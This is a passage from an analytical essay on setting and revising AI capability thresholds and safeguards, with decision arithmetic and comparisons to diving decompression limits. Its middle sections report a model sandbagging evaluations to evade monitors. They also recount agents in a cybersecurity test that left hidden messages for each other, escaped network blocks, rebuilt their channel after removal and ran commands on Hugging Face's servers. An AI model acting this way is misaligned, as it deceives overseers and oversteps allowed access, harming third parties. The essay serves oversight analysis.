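With C = 1 and L = 50, in whatever unit the developer uses for both, it should act when the probability of danger exceeds 2%. A tenfold error in L changes this figure tenfold:

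| Loss averted (L) | Act above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

A developer that applies safeguards only when danger is more likely than not treats those safeguards as half as bad as the catastrophe.

Underestimating L is a worse mistake than overestimating it, because unnecessary safeguards waste at most C, while the expected loss from omitting needed ones can be many times larger. Suppose the probability of danger is 1%, safeguards cost 1, and the developer believes L is 50. Safeguards would avert an expected loss of 0.5, so the developer omits them. If L is really 500, they would have averted 5, and omitting them leaves the developer worse off by 4 on average. Now suppose the probability is 10% and the developer still believes L is 50, so it adds safeguards. If L is really 5, they avert only 0.5, and the developer is worse off by 0.5.

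A developer that is unsure about L should therefore use the average of the possible values, not the middle one. If 5, 50 and 500 are equally likely, the average is 185, and the developer should act above 0.54%, about a quarter of the threshold that the middle value gives.

The cost can change too. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 switched users to a less capable model after some harmless biology questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related switches by about 85%. If these switches made up the whole cost and the protection stayed the same, C would fall from 1 to 0.15, and the developer should act above 0.3%. Temporary measures may have an even lower cost. On 7 August, OpenAI had to decide only whether to tighten security while it ran more tests, not whether to restrict Astra permanently.

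Nobody can measure L for a biological attack. A large enough guess at L will justify any safeguard, and a large enough C will justify doing nothing. The rule is still useful because it shows what a decision assumes. A company that puts the probability of danger at 5% and declines to act must believe that the safeguards cost more than a twentieth of the loss they would avert, and other people can dispute that claim.

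### How good a test must be to rule danger out

A clean test result lowers the probability of danger but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose that a developer initially puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 20%. Its test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the test finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%

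This probability is still above 2%, so the developer should add the safeguards even though the model passed. If the test detected 95% of dangerous models, the probability would fall to 1.3% and the developer could omit the safeguards. If L were 500 instead of 50, the test would have to detect more than 99% of dangerous models before the developer could omit them.

It is hard to show that any test is that sensitive, particularly if a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to behave that way, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the result makes it harder to treat a low score as proof of low ability. For models that sandbag, OpenAI's 2025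 framework recommends either drawing out the hidden ability or using a conservative upper estimate of it.

### How soon a test notices

Suppose a developer tests at a fixed interval T, and each test has a chance s of catching a model that is over the threshold. On average, a crossing happens halfway between two tests, and every test that fails to notice it adds another interval. The average delay is

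T/2 + T × (1 − s)/s

| Interval | Chance that a test catches it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| 3 months | 90% | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 6 months | 90% | 3.7 months |

A thorough test every six months detects a crossing sooner, on average, than a rushed one every three months. The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the crossing. If the rushed test misses the same things every time, repeating it won't help, so its average delay will be even longer.

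The range of abilities that the tests cover also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, rate danger from 0 to 10, set the threshold at 5, and assume AI advances one point per step. If tests detect danger at a rate k per point, the chance that they have still missed the crossing x points past the threshold is e^(−kx). The weaker tests in the paper have a rate of 0.5 and the stronger ones a rate of 2. By the top of the scale, the weaker tests have missed the crossing about 8% of the time and the stronger ones almost never. When the tests do detect it, the average lag is 1.5 steps for the weaker tests and 0.5 for the stronger.

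Bova and colleagues then lowered the rate to 0.1 for everything above 6 points, as if evaluators had run out of resources to write harder tests. The weaker tests now missed the crossing altogether 40% of the time, and the stronger ones about 10%. When the threshold was above the well-tested range, both missed it more than 80% of the time. Concentrating on the hardest tests also worked badly, because evaluators had a poor idea of how dangerous models were until the models were well past the threshold.

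The rates are invented, and the model leaves out false alarms. Still, it gives a good reason to write tests for abilities well beyond the capability threshold, so that a later test will probably catch an AI system that the first few miss.

Even perfect tests may give no warning if models improve in large jumps, because an alert threshold helps only if a tested model lands between it and the capability threshold. Suppose the alert is set at one-sixth of the effective compute of the capability threshold, like Anthropic's old buffer, and each model the developer tests has 16 times the effective compute of the last. Sixfold is 2.6 doublings and sixteenfold is 4, so if models are equally likely to land anywhere on a scale of doublings, the chance that one lands in the gap is 2.6/4, or 65%. In the other 35% of cases, the first model to set off the alert is already over the capability threshold.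 Testing unfinished versions during training makes the jumps smaller, but it helps less with a new method, which may raise ability sharply with little extra compute.

### Deciding afterwards what a threshold meant

A company can run good tests on time and still avoid concluding that it has crossed its own threshold if the wording is vague enough. Bova and colleagues describe how this may happen without any plan to deceive. Staff dismiss the first warning as a false positive and then, often close to a deadline, put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

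*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that thresholds such as CB-2 favour a verdict of "not crossed" even when everyone acts in good faith. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and it can't ethically test that path. But it can conclude that the model hasn't crossed by pointing to a single missing or uncertain step.

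This is a good argument, but a step the model cannot do is still relevant evidence, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. The evidence is weak if the attackers can do that step without AI, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which may already have some of the skills the model lacks.

The proposed remedy is to set warning levels between the main thresholds, based on things a company can measure. These might include how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how much they have to correct its work. The company would commit in advance to the safeguards that each level triggers. Partial evidence would then count in favour of acting, and the company would have to justify not acting.

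Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a step in this direction, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't explain. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. An update may well improve the threshold, but it makes successive verdicts hard to compare unless the company also applies the new wording to its older models.

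Companies can fairly reply that fixed tests become outdated. If OpenAI had tied its Critical rating to an ExploitBench score, it would have relied on a test whose answers Astra might have seen. Astra also scored 100%, so the test could not have measured any improvement in the next model. For this reason OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". Judgement also led companies to be cautious about Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra. But if they had decided the other way on the same unclear evidence, the written thresholds would have given outsiders little basis for objecting.

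A developer can answer much of this objection by keeping the rule fixed and letting the tests change. The rule would state in advance what kind of task a model must complete, with how much human help, and which safeguards follow if it does. The developer could then replace a test that had become too easy, if it first ran some older models on both the old test and the new one. Suppose a model that scored 40 on the old test scores 25 on its harder replacement. An alert set at 50 on the old test should then be set well below 50 on the new one. OpenAI ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on its new set of software flaws, which gave one point of comparison for the new scores. The developer should work out the new alert threshold before it tests the next model, because afterwards it could choose whichever conversion suited the result.

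## Revising limits after incidents and field data

Even a rule that a developer sets in advance will need to change if someone is hurt despite compliance with it, or if years of use suggest it was stricter than necessary. Divers have revised their limits for both reasons. These revisions sometimes took decades, even though divers usually had far more cases to learn from than AI developers do.

### Injuries on the longest dives

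The US Navy published its standard air tables in 1957 and kept them for half a century. It had reason to replace them because about 200 dives in its log from the 1970s had ended in decompression sickness (DCS), and the rate tended to be higher on longer schedules.

Navy researchers proposed safer tables in 1993, but the fleet found them too slow. New air tables arrived only in 2008, from a version of the Thalmann algorithm, which requires longer stops after long dives. The time that divers could spend at depth without needing any stops also changed, though not everywhere:

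| Depth | 1957 limit | 2008 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 200 min | 163 min |
| 15 m | 100 min | 92 min |
| 18 m | 60 min | 60 min |
| 30 m | 25 min | 25 min |

The Navy cut the limit at 12 metres by almost a fifth and kept the two deeper limits unchanged. Applying a single percentage margin to the old table would have shortened all four limits, including those for short dives, where the record gave less reason for a change.

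The Navy has relaxed schedules too. It later adopted a shorter ascent for the dive used in its deep-stop trial. The trial gave some support for this change, since the shallow-stop schedule led to only three cases of decompression sickness in 192 dives.

Shields and Lee, who thought no rate of serious decompression sickness (DCS) was acceptable at work, surveyed commercial air diving in the British sector of the North Sea in 1982 and 1983. They compared dives using a severity index, P√t, where P is the absolute pressure in bar and t is the time at depth in minutes. DCS became more common as the index rose. In 1986, Britain's Department of Energy responded by capping the time divers could spend at each depth.

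The Health and Safety Executive, which took over the regulation of offshore diving, still publishes caps of this kind. For divers who make their stops in the water, they include 120 minutes at 18 metres, 50 minutes at 30 metres and 20 minutes at 51 metres. The index for these dives is 31, 28 and 27, so the caps hold it roughly level. The regulator left the tables unchanged and stopped divers from using the part where the injuries clustered, so it didn't have to decide which decompression model was right.

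Comex, a French diving company, reduced DCS among its saturation divers without such a clear turning point. These divers live under pressure for days or weeks, until their tissues can absorb no more gas, and then decompress once, over several days. Imbert and colleagues report that about 1% got DCS in 1977 and about 0.5% in 1992, and that companies in the North Sea now consider it rare. They attribute the improvement largely to how the industry approves new procedures. A company's safety managers control each step of validation, and its clients and the authorities demand a documented case before they accept a procedure.

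That explanation is plausible, but nobody ran the old and new procedures side by side, and other things about the work may have changed in 15 years. A halving of such a low rate is also hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 4,700 decompressions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of doing so. Only an organisation that keeps records for years, and counts uneventful decompressions as well as injuries, can learn from rates this low.

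### Eight injured divers out of 320

A list of injuries is easy to misread, as the DAN Europe database shows. Only eight of its 320 cases of decompression sickness had exceeded the model's limit, so Cialoni and colleagues concluded that the model would have predicted just 2.5% of the injuries.

But most dives stay inside the limit, so most injuries would happen there even if the limit were a good one. To learn whether crossing it is dangerous, we also need to know how many of all dives cross it. Among the injured, the odds of having crossed it were 8 to 312. Dividing these by the odds among all dives shows how much more likely DCS is after a dive that goes over:

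| Share of all dives over the limit | Odds of DCS, relative to a dive inside it |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | About 50 times higher |
| 0.5% | About 5 times higher |
| 2.5% | The same |
| 10% | About a quarter |

The database suggests that the share of dives exceeding the limit is near the values at the top of the table. Divers reported skipping decompression stops only 20 times in 39,099 recorded dives, or 0.05%. The true share may be higher, because skipping a stop isn't quite the same as exceeding a calculated gas limit. But it would have to reach 2.5%, or almost 1,000 dives, for the eight cases to suggest that the limit made no difference.

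The same data can't show how risky diving is. The 320 injuries in 39,099 dives give a rate of 0.8%, some 80 times the usual estimate for recreational divers. DAN's *Gradient Factors Can Be Used To Control For Depth-Time Exposure*, about an earlier analysis of this database, explains that the researchers collected most of the ordinary dives as they happened but most of the injuries afterwards. The comparison in the table is still valid if the divers who reported their injuries had broken the limit about as often as other injured divers. They may have broken it less often, because someone who has ignored a dive computer may be embarrassed to send in the record.

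There is better evidence that the limit is in the wrong place. The injured divers had reached 79% of the permitted excess on average, compared with 66% for all recorded dives, and 236 of the 320 had peaked between 70% and 90%. Risk seems to rise with gas loading well before the limit. DAN therefore advises divers not to set their gradient factor above 80%. Following this advice would have changed at most 142 (44%) of the 320 dives that ended in DCS, and some of those divers would probably have fallen ill anyway. It is harder to judge how many harmless dives the advice would also have restricted, because Cialoni and his co-authors give only the average and the range, not the number of dives above 80%.

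They also suspect that the algorithm sets poor limits for its medium compartments, which have half-times of 27 and 38 minutes. These compartments were the most heavily loaded in 76% of the injuries, but also in 70% of all dives, so the excess is small. The slow compartments were the most heavily loaded in 8.1% of the injuries and 5.5% of the dives. That excess is larger in relative terms, but it is based on only about 26 cases.

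### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face break-in

Few AI incidents have a detailed public record. The most detailed record is of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 26 May an agent used the store to reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to block access.

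On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Security staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which incidentally wiped the agents' messages. The tests then resumed. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages and get online, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection.

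A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, during tests run with reduced safeguards. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity but not Critical. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. If the research model was about as capable as Sol, it caused this harm while below the threshold meant to prevent it.

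The harm model was probably a bigger problem than poor measurement of capability. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already given reason to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. The harm model was based on the assumptions that danger begins mainly when outsiders get hold of a model and that the test environment would contain everything before that.

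OpenAI's first response was to stop all runs in its research clusters in which a leading model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let them resume one by one as it secured them. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI describes the more lasting changes:

- Stronger isolation now separates code that a model writes from the internet and from internal networks, so that a single breach shouldn't open either.
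- Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. It had previously covered only the work that OpenAI considered riskiest.
- When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The second change matters most for thresholds. By making Sol's level the trigger, OpenAI moved an important development safeguard from Critical down to roughly High. It also said it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. Unlike the early July response, the 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

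Like the North Sea survey, the investigation also showed where the problems were concentrated. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that reasoned at length about a task they couldn't solve were the most likely to look for a way out. A developer could therefore reduce the risk before understanding its cause, by removing tasks that may have no solution or by letting agents give up without penalty.

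Most of this came too late to act on the early warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The people who led the July repair did not know about the message board. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore omits the six weeks when a response might have prevented the attack.

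### How Anthropic's thresholds have moved

OpenAI tightened its rules after an incident. Anthropic has mostly revised its thresholds without one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a changelog that goes back to 2023, and five of the entries matter most here:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | At the level first set, it does not call for stronger safeguards |
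| February 2026 | The company drops commitments that it would have kept whatever its rivals did | A pause by one developer could leave the least careful in front |
| April 2026 | The AI research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat more closely |
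| July 2026 | AI progress as a whole must speed up before the AI research threshold counts as crossed | Discussion had exposed an unclear case |

Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could do this. Since a revision in October 2024, the policy has only required Anthropic to test such a model further and speed up its preparations. The company explained that the original threshold was a stopgap while it worked out what the threats were. The revision also removed the sixfold buffer.

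The February 2026 rewrite went further by dropping a public commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It also separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. GovAI thinks a company should be honest about such constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

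The rewrite came at an awkward time, two weeks after Anthropic determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold. Anthropic wrote then that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

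In Anthropic's example, AI progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase. If a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year and AI tools restored it to ninefold, the tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 is 9, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Under the wording introduced in July 2026, this would not cross the threshold.

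Anthropic reasons that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace isn't one. That makes sense while the shortage lasts, but if it ended, the same tools might push progress from ninefold to 81-fold quite suddenly. The threshold counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, so the company could still act in time if its staff foresaw the end of the shortage.

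### Telling learning from loosening

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revised a limit because it learned the limit was badly placed or because it found the limit inconvenient. Four questions help to distinguish the two cases.

When a company changes a limit, one test is whether it cites new evidence. The Navy could cite about 200 injuries. A new argument can also justify a change, but it is harder for critics to check than an injury count.

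A change to a safety limit is easier to trust if it comes before a model nears that limit. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

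**Who approved it?** Approval counts for more when it comes from somebody who gains nothing from a looser limit.

Has the company published the old limit's wording and how models performed against it, so that others can work out what effect the change had?

Here are the answers for two of Anthropic's revisions, both of which made a threshold harder to cross or reduced what crossing it required:

| Question | Autonomous replication, October 2024 | AI research, July 2026 |
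|---|---|---|
| New evidence? | None in the changelog, only a changed view of the danger | No measurement, but a real gap in the definition |
| Before a model neared the limit? | Probably | No, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out since at least February |
| Who approved it? | The company's own governing bodies | The same |
| Old record published? | Old policy, and a list of where Anthropic had broken it | Old policy, but no verdict under the old wording in the changelog |

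The 2024 revision is somewhat better, mainly because of its timing. However, Anthropic acknowledged that in its latest round of tests it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy before it changed the policy itself. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test of the same ability. Results for one model on both sets of tasks would have let outsiders check this.

Approval is the weakest point of both. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Consulting the Trust is a safeguard, but the Trust can't veto changes to the policy. The two people who propose a new threshold also make the final decision on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately.

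Later events suggest that Anthropic did not rewrite the AI research threshold in July to avoid crossing it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

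Still, the announcement may have had less effect than it seems. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, concludes with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's direction. But the policy makes outside review automatic only for heavily redacted reports on models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold as a company without having to get an outside review, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requested one.

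The question about timing can be unfair to an honest company, which learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. Anthropic could hardly have discovered in 2023 how hard it would be to define a doubling of AI progress. Such a company can report whether the model crosses the threshold under the old wording and under the new. Readers can then see exactly what the company gained from the change, if anything. If the two results match, the change made no difference to that model, and its timing matters much less.

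Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists each former goal with its original wording, target date and outcome. In February, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It said it was moderately confident of meeting the goal by January 2027, and reported success in October. A similar record for capability thresholds would list each past wording, the models that came near it and why it was dropped.

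### What a quiet record can show

Comex could learn from its air dives because most of the injuries were mild. It recorded 35 cases of DCS in 33,809 exposures, and only three affected the nervous system. The other 32 involved pain or other mild symptoms, which doctors could treat. The 95% confidence interval for the overall risk is about 0.07% to 0.14%, so the company would have noticed if a new table had tripled that risk.

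We have no such count for the catastrophes that AI thresholds address. In the three years since Anthropic published its first policy, nobody has recorded an AI-assisted attack on that scale. If the chance of an attack were the same each year, three years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above 63%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an attack.

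The quiet years also do little to show which of the more reasonable estimates is right. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and we trust them equally at first. Three years without a catastrophe are 97% likely if the first expert is right and 73% likely if the second is, so they should raise our confidence in the first only from 50% to 57%. A company that cites its clean record as a reason to raise a threshold is relying on similarly weak evidence.

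A clean record is also only informative if the developer has looked for incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic discovered evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Until then, Anthropic's record had looked clean. Reporting rules may not bring out such incidents either. The Next Web adds that Europe's rules may not cover the internal-only model that did most of the work in the OpenAI incident.

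Developers should collect data on smaller incidents, which are AI's closest equivalent to mild symptoms of decompression sickness (DCS), such as a sore knee. They also need to record the total number of runs, as the DAN Europe database does with dives. Ten unauthorised connections in a month could mean that safeguards are improving or failing, depending on whether the agents made a million runs or ten thousand. The runs must also be comparable. Imbert and colleagues cite a survey in which the rate of DCS ranged from 0.7 per 10,000 dives in basic recreational diving to 17 per 10,000 among wreck divers. Adding millions of easy dives to the total would hide the risk of wreck diving. Similarly, a billion uneventful chatbot conversations provide almost no evidence about agents that have tools, reduced safeguards and a task they can't solve.

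Two further differences make AI incidents harder to learn from. First, models, unlike divers' bodies, change between observations. If a developer tightens its safeguards in August and releases a new model in September, a low incident count in October could be due to either change. Second, agents can work around a repair. Changing a decompression table doesn't change how nitrogen leaves the body, but OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within days of losing it. An incident rate measured before a repair may therefore be a poor guide to the rate after it.

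Developers have one advantage over diving researchers, who can't send the same diver down again in exactly the same condition. OpenAI quarantined the research model after the break-in, and a company that keeps such a model can run it again on the same tasks, in a sealed copy of the old environment and in the new one. If the agents escape from the old environment but not the new one, the new safeguards work against that model. The developer can then test its next model in the same two environments to separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the new model.
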